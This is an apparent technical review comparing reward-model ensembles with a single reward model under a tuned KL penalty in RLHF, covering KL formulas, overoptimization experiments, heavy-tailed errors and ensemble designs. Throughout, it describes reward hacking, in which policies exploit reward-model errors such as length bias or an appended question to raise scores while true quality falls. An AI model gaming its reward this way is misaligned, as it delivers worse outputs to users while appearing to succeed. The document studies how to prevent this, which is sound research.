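# Reward model ensembles compared with a single reward model and a tuned KL penalty

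## Reward models, overoptimization and the two remedies

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. Because the scores are only estimates, optimizing the policy too hard for them pushes it towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the scores rise while the responses get worse.

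The usual remedy for overoptimization is a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. A newer remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and discount high scores when the models disagree. The experiments that established how the two are compared date from 2022 to 2024 and used small models.

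### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The raw material is a large set of human choices between pairs of texts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered about 65,000 of them at OpenAI: a labeller read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picked the better summary. The team then took a language model that could already write such summaries, gave it a new output layer that produces one number, and trained it so that the difference between two scores predicts the labeller's choice. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952 that serves equally well for sports results. For a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂ and a score r, it gives

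P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P over the dataset, where P is the probability the model gives to the labeller's choice. The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by three points and about 3.05 when the rejected response does, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

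The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that this is a problem for ensembles, because the lowest of five scores is meaningless if each reward model has its own zero point for each prompt. They added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

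A reward model trained this way is good but imperfect. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs by adding "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and want no advice. Their smaller reward model (1.3 billion parameters) scored the altered summary above the original about two times in three, and the larger one (6.7 billion) did so about a quarter of the time. It also favoured longer summaries. Where an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version about three times in four, and the model did so under two thirds of the time. Errors like these do little harm when the reward model only grades ordinary summaries, but they start to matter once an optimizer searches for summaries that score highly.

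### PPO, best-of-n and the distance they travel

That search takes two forms in this literature. The simpler is best-of-n, which changes no weights. The policy generates n responses to the same prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), changes the policy's weights. For text, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) treats each response as an episode and each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model gives each finished response a single score. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score at each point in the text. Each token gets an "advantage", which is positive if the outcome was better than the value model's estimate. The update makes tokens with positive advantage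 more likely and the others less likely.

PPO's particular contribution is to discourage large changes in a single update. It compares a token's new probability with its probability just before the update, and once the ratio leaves a narrow band, moving it further out no longer increases the objective. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the common setting of 0.2, which makes the band 0.8 to 1.2. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the algorithm this way. However, PPO makes this comparison only with the most recent version of the policy, so thousands of small updates can still move the policy far from where it started.

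The usual measure of that journey is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over responses y drawn from π of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence compares how likely the new policy's responses are under the new policy and under the old one. For each response drawn from the new policy, take the ratio of the two probabilities, new over old. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over many draws. It is measured in nats and is zero when the policies are identical. If every response the new policy produces were about 2.7 times likelier than before, the divergence would be one nat. A factor of about 20 would give three nats.

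For best-of-n the divergence has a formula, and a short derivation shows where it comes from. Rank everything the reference policy might write by its reward-model score, and let u be the share of its output that scores no higher than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a level u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes a response at level u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that factor is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n. Hence

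KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

With n = 64, the largest value that Eisenstein and colleagues used, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. With n = 12,500, the largest that Coste and colleagues used, it is 9.43 − 1.00, or about 8.4 nats. Nearly two hundred times as many samples therefore add only about five nats. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues roughly 700 GPU-hours.

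The formula is an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and showed that the bound is close only when the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n grows, best-of-n can at most always return the better output, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula gives 3.2 nats for n = 64 and keeps rising with n. They also bound the error by 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest single response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is under 0.01 nats. At n = 12,500, the same δ gives a bound too loose to be useful, and δ would have to be a few in a hundred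 billion to restore the guarantee. Long answers probably meet that condition easily, but prompts with one short, obvious answer will not.

PPO and best-of-n also can't be compared directly by KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve responses and to overoptimize them. Coste and colleagues plot PPO runs out to a KL of 150, against 8.4 for their most extreme best-of-n, and they calculate the two differently. A KL of 8 is therefore heavy optimization for best-of-n but light for PPO, so comparing an ensemble with a single reward model makes sense only within one method.

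### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against one reward model, optimizing some more heavily than others, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization the labellers liked them less while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The stage where the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls is called overoptimization. Many authors call the behaviour behind it reward hacking.

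Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They separate two mechanisms that matter for judging the remedies. In the first, the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, so selecting high scores partly selects for lucky noise. If noise and quality have equal variance, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. This kind of noise therefore reduces the gain in quality but cannot make quality fall.

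Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a different cause, which is that the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will keep giving higher scores to longer answers well beyond the range where length helps.

Tracing the full rise and fall with human labellers would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on real human preferences. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model as the truth. A policy generated 100,000 pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train much smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion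 parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model, which was not used in the optimisation. This let them measure the gap between the two scores at every step without further human labelling.

One of their prompts, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, illustrates overoptimization of a proxy with 12 million parameters. Among 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 responses, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a tornado and flying debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single prompts are erratic. Among 30,000 responses, the proxy's top choice was a passable line about potholes, which also scored well on the gold model. The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over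 many prompts.

Later studies kept this design but changed the models and labels. Coste and colleagues used openly available models, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. In half of their experiments, they also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels, because human labellers disagree at roughly that rate. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on real annotations and used a larger reward model only for the final evaluation. That larger model was trained on the same data as the models under test and might share their mistakes, so they added a separate language model as a second evaluator.

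Whichever models are used, the gold model is itself a reward model, so its errors about human preferences count as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that results may not carry over to human labellers, because reward models tend to resemble one another. This similarity is a particular concern for ensembles, whose value depends on how much reward models differ.

### The two remedies

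The KL penalty changes what PPO maximises. In place of the plain score, each response earns

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

and averaged over responses the last term is β times the KL divergence. The KL coefficient β sets the price of distance. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text the reward model saw in training. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), added the penalty expressly against overoptimization, and a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still gives it as the standard form of RLHF. Best-of-n has no β, and there the choice of n does the same job. The objection, which Eisenstein and colleagues press, is that the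 penalty takes no account of whether the score is right. It charges a real improvement as much as an exploit at the same distance, and how true reward responds to β is an empirical matter.

An ensemble aims to make the score itself more reliable. Developers usually train about five reward models on the same comparisons and vary only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The models agree on text similar to their training data. Developers hope that on unfamiliar text the models will make different errors, so that when one greatly overrates a response, another will score it as mediocre. A cautious rule for combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, then keeps the reward low. Coste and colleagues also argue that an ensemble takes less compute than a larger reward model, which resists overoptimization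 better too but has to be pretrained. The ensemble needs only several fine-tuning runs on an existing model.

Both remedies restrain the policy, which makes them hard to compare. A cautious ensemble score gives unusual responses less reward, so the policy may simply move less far from its starting point, much as it would under a larger β. If an ensemble beats a single reward model with no KL penalty, or with an untuned β, the gain may come from restraint that tuning β would also have provided. Comparing the reward–KL frontiers, the highest true reward each method reaches at each KL divergence, shows whether this is so. Tuning β finds the best point on the single model's frontier. The ensemble is worth the extra compute of training and running five reward models only if it reaches a higher true reward than that. A developer should therefore tune β for the single reward model first, or n in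 the case of best-of-n, and then measure how much the ensemble still adds.

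## What the KL coefficient does and what a fair sweep requires

With one reward model and a KL penalty, training searches for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt x the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Rearranging the objective for a single prompt gives J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Here log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, reach the same form one token at a time, and point out that the divergences at the separate tokens add up to the divergence of the whole response. Penalising each token therefore amounts to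 penalising the response.

So the optimal policy is the reference policy with its responses reweighted by score. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes the effect on any two outputs as a ratio:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one becomes about 1.1 times as likely as the other with β = 10, about 2.7 times with β = 1, and about 22,000 times with β = 0.1. A large β therefore leaves the policy close to where it started, while a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses it can find, even ones that the reference policy would almost never write. If the reference policy writes one response a million times less often than another, the rarer one becomes equally likely once its score is 13.8 × β higher, which is nearly 14 points at β = 1 and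 only 1.4 points at β = 0.1.

The ratio also shows that β can't correct the reward model's ranking of two responses. If the reward model gives the worse response the higher score, every value of β shifts probability towards it, and a larger β only shifts less. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling both β and every score leaves the policy unchanged.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives a closed form for how KL divergence and true reward change with the penalty weight when the set of possible responses is finite. Differentiating π* gives a simple version of this result. As β falls, true reward rises while score and true quality are positively correlated among the responses the policy currently writes, and falls once that correlation turns negative. True reward is highest at the β where the correlation reaches zero. Because this β depends on true quality,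 developers can't determine it from the reward model alone and need a sweep to find it.

All of this describes the optimum, π*. PPO runs for a limited number of steps and may stop well short of it, so the practical effect of β has to be measured.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

The best-known experiment is in the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues (2022). They used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, repeated the run with several KL coefficients, and scored every run with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while under the heavier penalties it levelled off. But when they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, the runs fell on one curve, so a run with no penalty did as well as a penalised run at the same KL divergence.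 Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty to early stopping.

The penalty's one effect was to widen the gap between proxy and gold scores. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the team set β to zero in all its other experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets stopping a run at a chosen KL divergence as itself a form of KL regularisation. On that reading, the experiment compared two ways of limiting KL divergence, and they were equally good for true reward.

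Gao and colleagues warn that they had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), and they mostly used default PPO settings. They also say they do not know why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The experiment covers only one policy size and one reward-model size.

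Later work has sometimes relied on the finding without the caveat. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) cited Gao and colleagues when they set the KL penalty to zero in all their PPO experiments, although their policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and their reward models were quite different from those Gao and colleagues used.

Some later results that look like contradictions probably aren't. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. But that experiment compares finished policies, and a penalty that stops a run before performance declines will produce a better finished policy even if the reward–KL frontier has not moved.

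The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) disagrees more directly. It says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a wider gap between proxy and gold scores at a given distance with a higher penalty. Their measurement is the better evidence for their own setting, but given their warning, the textbook may be right in other settings.

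*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output that doesn't use a reference policy. The experiments trained summarization policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with a simpler relative of PPO. At a learning rate where the KL-penalised runs stayed stable, the runs with the bonus quickly overoptimized. At a tenth of that rate, though, the 1-billion-parameter policy improved on its starting point even with the bonus set to zero, so a low learning rate alone can limit overoptimization. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at a KL divergence that did no obvious harm to the other two. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Çağatan and Akgün ran one seed per configuration and say they can't fully separate the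 pattern they found from run-to-run variation, but it is still a reason not to reuse a β or a KL limit from another paper.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) poses the most serious challenge to the idea of a single frontier. It tests "reference resets", in which training stops periodically and the current policy becomes the new reference. By the formula for π*, each reset multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β), so the optimum in round i is the same as with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. Resets still beat both a weaker β held constant from the start and a schedule that lowered β to β/i in round i, so performance depends on more than the optimum. The schedule was itself a clear improvement on a fixed β. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a good region it has already found,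 while lowering β only lets it move further from the original reference.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several strengths with a method that restricts the policy to responses like those in the reward model's training data. It finds that the KL penalty fails at distances from the reference policy where the other method still works. A fair comparison therefore needs at least a sweep over constant values of β for the single reward model, which may perform better still with a different form of regularization.

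### Heavy-tailed errors

Tuning β assumes that a policy close to the reference is fairly safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption can fail completely. The paper treats the score as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). A normal distribution is light-tailed because this probability shrinks faster than an exponential.

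The construction raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. The average score rises by about c, because the policy scores at least t in a fraction c/t of its responses. The resulting KL divergence is about (c/t) · log[(c/t) / p], where p is the probability that the reference policy scores above t.

If c = 1, t = 1,000 and p = 1/t³, or one in a billion, the new policy behaves like the reference 999 times in 1,000 and produces a response scoring at least t once. Its average reward rises by a point or more, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.014 nats. Raising t moves this divergence towards zero. The same gain requires about 1 nat with an exponential tail, where p = e^(−t), and about 500 nats with a normal tail. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the heavy-tailed policy is no better than the reference,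 and its KL divergence does not reveal the problem.

In the opposite case, quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. The true quality of π* then grows without bound as β shrinks to zero. Overoptimization never occurs, so the only mistake a developer can make in choosing β is to set it too high.

The theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together in ordinary penalised training. They worry more about runs that cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target, which is common practice. Under a cap, a policy that already hacks occasionally can raise its score by making the hacks more extreme, possibly at the expense of quality.

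They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Scores on random token strings looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that beat the average by about 1.9 points, but the text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. This is somewhat reassuring, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

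If these reward models have light tails, the theorem seems to imply that Gao and colleagues should not have seen overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the theorem's assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of a response's quality. The two are related, because features that fool the reward model may also make a response worse. Overoptimization can occur even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the scores are noisy for mediocre responses and exact for very good and very bad ones, so selecting for very high scores mostly finds mediocre responses whose scores are too high by chance. They leave open the possibility that better searches would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

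*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) trained attacks on a reward model and found that the attacks produced heavier-than-normal tails. Under a KL penalty, the target score kept rising with distance while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The gold reward was much steadier when the KL divergence was replaced with a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. The jackpot policy above shows why. Its KL divergence is only 0.014 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9 because the jackpot has become a million times likelier.

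*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns training against automatic checkers, states that in general a KL bound implies that hacks are rare only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the bound is small. A bound of 3.2 nats, the formula's value for best-of-64, can be too large. If the reference policy produces a hack once in a million responses, a policy 3.2 nats away could produce one in about 27% of its responses. Best-of-64 itself could not, because it never makes any response more than 64 times as likely.

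An ensemble might help against heavy-tailed reward errors where no value of β can, provided its members make their extreme errors on different texts. Capping the reward takes less compute because it needs no extra reward models, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

### Fitted curves and the endpoint trap

Gao and colleagues summarised their results in two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. With their coefficients written as a and b, to keep β for the penalty, the fits are

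best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d).

They found both forms by trial. They chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They trust the reinforcement learning curve less near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, and in reinforcement learning a single value of a fitted every proxy size.

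The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). As an invented example of how this affects a comparison, let a = 1 for both a single reward model and an ensemble, with b = 0.25 for the single model and b = 0.17 for the ensemble.

| Where the comparison is made | Single model | Ensemble | Ensemble's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 64 (3.2 nats) | 0.99 | 1.24 | 26% |
| n = 12,500 (8.4 nats) | 0.80 | 1.47 | 85% |
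| Each at its own best n | 1.00 (n ≈ 150) | 1.47 (n ≈ 15,500) | 47% |

The single model's gain peaks at 4 nats and has fallen by a fifth at n = 12,500, where the ensemble is almost exactly at its peak. An experimenter who reports only that endpoint finds an 85% advantage for the ensemble, but nearly half of it comes from running the single model far past the point where anyone would use it. Larger endpoints inflate the advantage further, and it grows without limit as the endpoint approaches 16 nats, where the single model's gain is zero and the ensemble's is still positive. A developer who tunes n would get the 47% advantage between the two peaks.

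The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so its position is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of about 20 nats to about 106. If an ensemble lowers b at all, its best operating point may lie far from the single model's, and one fixed β will suit at most one of them.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tests this kind of curve on more recent models and examines how it depends on data. The study used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It optimised both by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and by calculating π* directly, reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by exp(r/β). In the resulting scaling law, the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and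 K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The square root of K matches the early part of the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted. The log M term is new, and it means that the useful distance from the reference policy grows only slowly with the amount of preference data.

For the smallest proxy, the predicted dependence on M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80% for a square root of M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so it is clearer that peak gain grows slowly with M than exactly what form the growth takes. The study trained no policy, so it did not test PPO.

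In their theory, the upper limit on the gain holds however the developer uses the comparisons to build a score. An ensemble of five reward models trained on the same comparisons can therefore bring the result closer to that limit but cannot raise it.

### The tests of a fair comparison

A fair experiment sweeps β separately for the single reward model and for the ensemble. Because β matters only through the ratio r/β, the same β restrains the two policies by different amounts whenever their reward scores have different spreads. Averaging several models' scores usually narrows the spread, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models changes it again.

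The best β, or the best n, should also lie inside the range of values tried. If the highest or lowest value gives the best result, the true optimum may lie outside the range. In the invented case above, a sweep that ended at n = 64 would put the ensemble's best result at the edge and understate its advantage, at 26% instead of 47%. A β range that stops too low would overstate it, because the single model would be overoptimized at every value tried.

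Both methods need the same freedom to stop early. If the penalty works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, then the best checkpoint of a run with no penalty is a strong baseline, and a comparison of final checkpoints leaves it out. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence during training and finds that its standard RLHF run overshot in KL and then came back, tracing a hook. A rule that halts training at the first crossing of a KL threshold would have stopped that run too soon. Saving checkpoints throughout training and choosing among them afterwards avoids this problem and lets the experimenter plot the whole frontier.

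The prompts used for that choice must differ from those used for the final score. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, and the bias grows with the number of settings tried. Suppose ten values of β are equally good and each measured reward has an independent error of 0.05. The best of the ten will look about 0.08 better than it is. An ensemble with mean-minus-variance scoring also has a variance weight λ to tune. Trying five values of λ for each β gives fifty settings and a bias of about 0.11. Choosing settings on the test prompts therefore favours the method with more settings to try. Aouad and colleagues choose n at the observed peak on their evaluation prompts. This has little effect on the shape of a scaling law, but it could change which of two closely matched methods scores higher.

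Several seeds are necessary because both reward-model training and policy training are noisy. Wen and colleagues built ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter model by flipping different shares of the training labels, and optimised a policy against each. Reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons led to policies of quite different quality. The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. If an ensemble is compared with only one reward model, its advantage could easily be due to chance, because that model may be unusually poor.

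This also makes it important to say which single model the ensemble outperformed. A developer who trains one reward model should expect the average result of the ensemble's members. A developer who trains all five can instead keep the best one, which is a harder and more relevant comparison because it takes the same compute to train as the ensemble and less to use. Given those correlations, accuracy is a weak guide to which member is best, so the experimenter should optimise against each of them and compare the results on development prompts.

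A comparison at equal compute should test an ensemble of five small reward models against a larger single model, not just a small one. In PPO, the ensemble needs five scoring passes for every response, and the same compute could run a single reward model about five times larger. That larger model is a serious alternative, and Coste and colleagues' objection that it must be pretrained does not apply if someone has already released a suitable one. Training on more data is another alternative. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, while 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better result.

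Finally, a fair sweep needs either human raters or a judge trained on different data from the reward models. A judge trained on the same comparisons will tend to miss the mistakes the reward models share but still catch those peculiar to one model, which are the ones an ensemble removes. The ensemble can then appear to have eliminated overoptimization when it has only eliminated the part the judge can detect.

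## How an ensemble is built and its scores combined

An ensemble can only catch an error that some of its members don't make, so the source of the members' differences matters as much as the number of members. Developers can create those differences in several ways, some of which take much more compute than others. They also have to shift the members' scores to a common zero point before using any rule to combine them into one reward.

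### Building the members

The simplest and most common design is a finetune ensemble, whose members share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Coste and colleagues trained every member on all of the comparisons, because a reward model trained on less data has a higher validation loss and performs worse. They found that adding a fourth member helped noticeably and adding a fifth helped little. An ensemble of k members takes k fine-tuning runs, and scoring each response takes k passes through a full model. If the language model has M parameters and the scoring layer has h, the ensemble holds k(M + h) parameters in memory.

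This design can need more memory than is available. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues built three reward models on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and used them for best-of-n. They couldn't run PPO with the same three, because training has to hold all of them in memory at once, alongside the policy. At two bytes per parameter, three such models take 42 gigabytes for their weights alone.

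A pretrain ensemble takes far more compute to create than a finetune ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed set both the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. No run completed a full pass through the corpus, so the five models learned from different text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Taking one reward model from each pretrained model gives a pretrain ensemble, and taking all five from the same pretrained model gives a finetune ensemble. Scoring takes the same compute either way. The extra compute goes into pretraining, and the pretrained models can be reused. The team used the same ones for all three of its tasks and has released them.

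Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by sharing most of the weights among the ensemble's members. It freezes a model's large weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. Each member has its own set of corrections, called an adapter, and its own scoring layer. The ensemble has M + k(h + a) parameters, where a is the number of parameters per adapter. Scoring is not much faster than with separate models, because each adapter changes the computation inside the network, so a response still needs k passes.

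Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone made poor reward models, because the frozen network had never learned to predict rewards. So they first fine-tuned the shared network, with all the scoring layers attached, on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters on a second set. The members therefore share reward training as well as pretraining, which is a weakness in an ensemble.

The other weakness is that adapter members turn out too alike. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add a training term that pushes them to differ. They stack one of the thin matrices from every member into a single tall matrix and reward a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). For two members with rank-1 adapters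 of equal size, the ratio is 1 if the adapters point in the same direction and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. This makes the members' weights differ, but whether it also makes their errors differ has to be tested.

An ensemble needs less memory and compute if its members share the whole network, called the encoder, and each has only its own scoring layer, or "head". The ensemble then occupies M + kh, which is hardly more than a single reward model, and scores a response in one forward pass. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter encoder. One pass over the comparisons was enough to train it, whereas their three separate reward models needed three passes each, or nine in all. When they gave the separate models only one pass each, the ensemble of those models no longer prevented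 overoptimization. They stopped at three heads on the grounds that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, which is not quite what Coste and colleagues reported. The drawback of sharing the encoder is that every head uses the same features, so none can detect a flaw that the encoder doesn't represent.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and then average their weights, parameter by parameter, into a single network, so scoring takes only as much compute as one reward model. Averaging two arbitrary neural networks usually produces a useless one. The method depends on an observation reported in *WARM*, that fine-tuned weights stay "linearly mode connected" if the models share their pretraining. Roughly, this means that the networks on a straight line between two members work about as well as the members do. Members of a pretrain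 ensemble have no shared starting point, so this justification does not cover them. If the members' weights are close together, the averaged network's score is approximately the mean of the members' scores. That score contains no information about how much the members disagree, so it can't be used in a cautious rule.

| Design | Training | Parameters held for scoring | Passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
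| Finetune ensemble | k fine-tuning runs | k(M + h) | k |
| Pretrain ensemble | k pretraining runs, then k fine-tuning runs | k(M + h) | k |
| LoRA adapters | one shared fine-tuning run, then k small ones | M + k(h + a) | k |
| Heads on a shared encoder | one fine-tuning run | M + kh | 1 |
| Weight averaging | k fine-tuning runs | M + h | 1 |

### A common zero point

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each member's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a constant specific to that member. Averaging the scores is safe because these constants change the average for every response to the prompt by the same amount, which leaves the ranking and the optimal policy π* unchanged.

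The minimum and the median have no such protection. Suppose the five members' constants for some prompt are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and their scores otherwise differ by only a few points. The minimum is then always the score of the member with constant 0, and the median is always the score of the member with constant 20, so in each case a single member determines which response scores highest.

The term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the training objective fixes these constants. For a preferred response with score r⁺ and a rejected one with score r⁻, their reward models in effect minimise the average of

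−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η · (r⁺ + r⁻)²,

with η = 0.01 in both of their preference tasks. (The paper prints the new term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would encourage large sums, but the term can only do its job as a penalty.) Scores of 8 and 6 become 1 and −1, and because nothing in the first part resists the shift, a small η is enough. All the members train on the same pairs, so a score of zero comes to mean the same thing for each of them, namely the middle of the training responses to that prompt. On a new prompt, the zero point depends on how each network generalises, and the constants may drift apart again.

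Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source, don't need this term because the labels already determine the level of the scores.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same principle without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains a policy directly on the comparisons, and β times the log-ratio between that policy and the reference policy serves as an implicit reward. The method trains several such policies, subtracts from each one's implicit reward that reward's average over recorded responses to the same prompt, and then takes the minimum across the policies. This works only for prompts with recorded responses.

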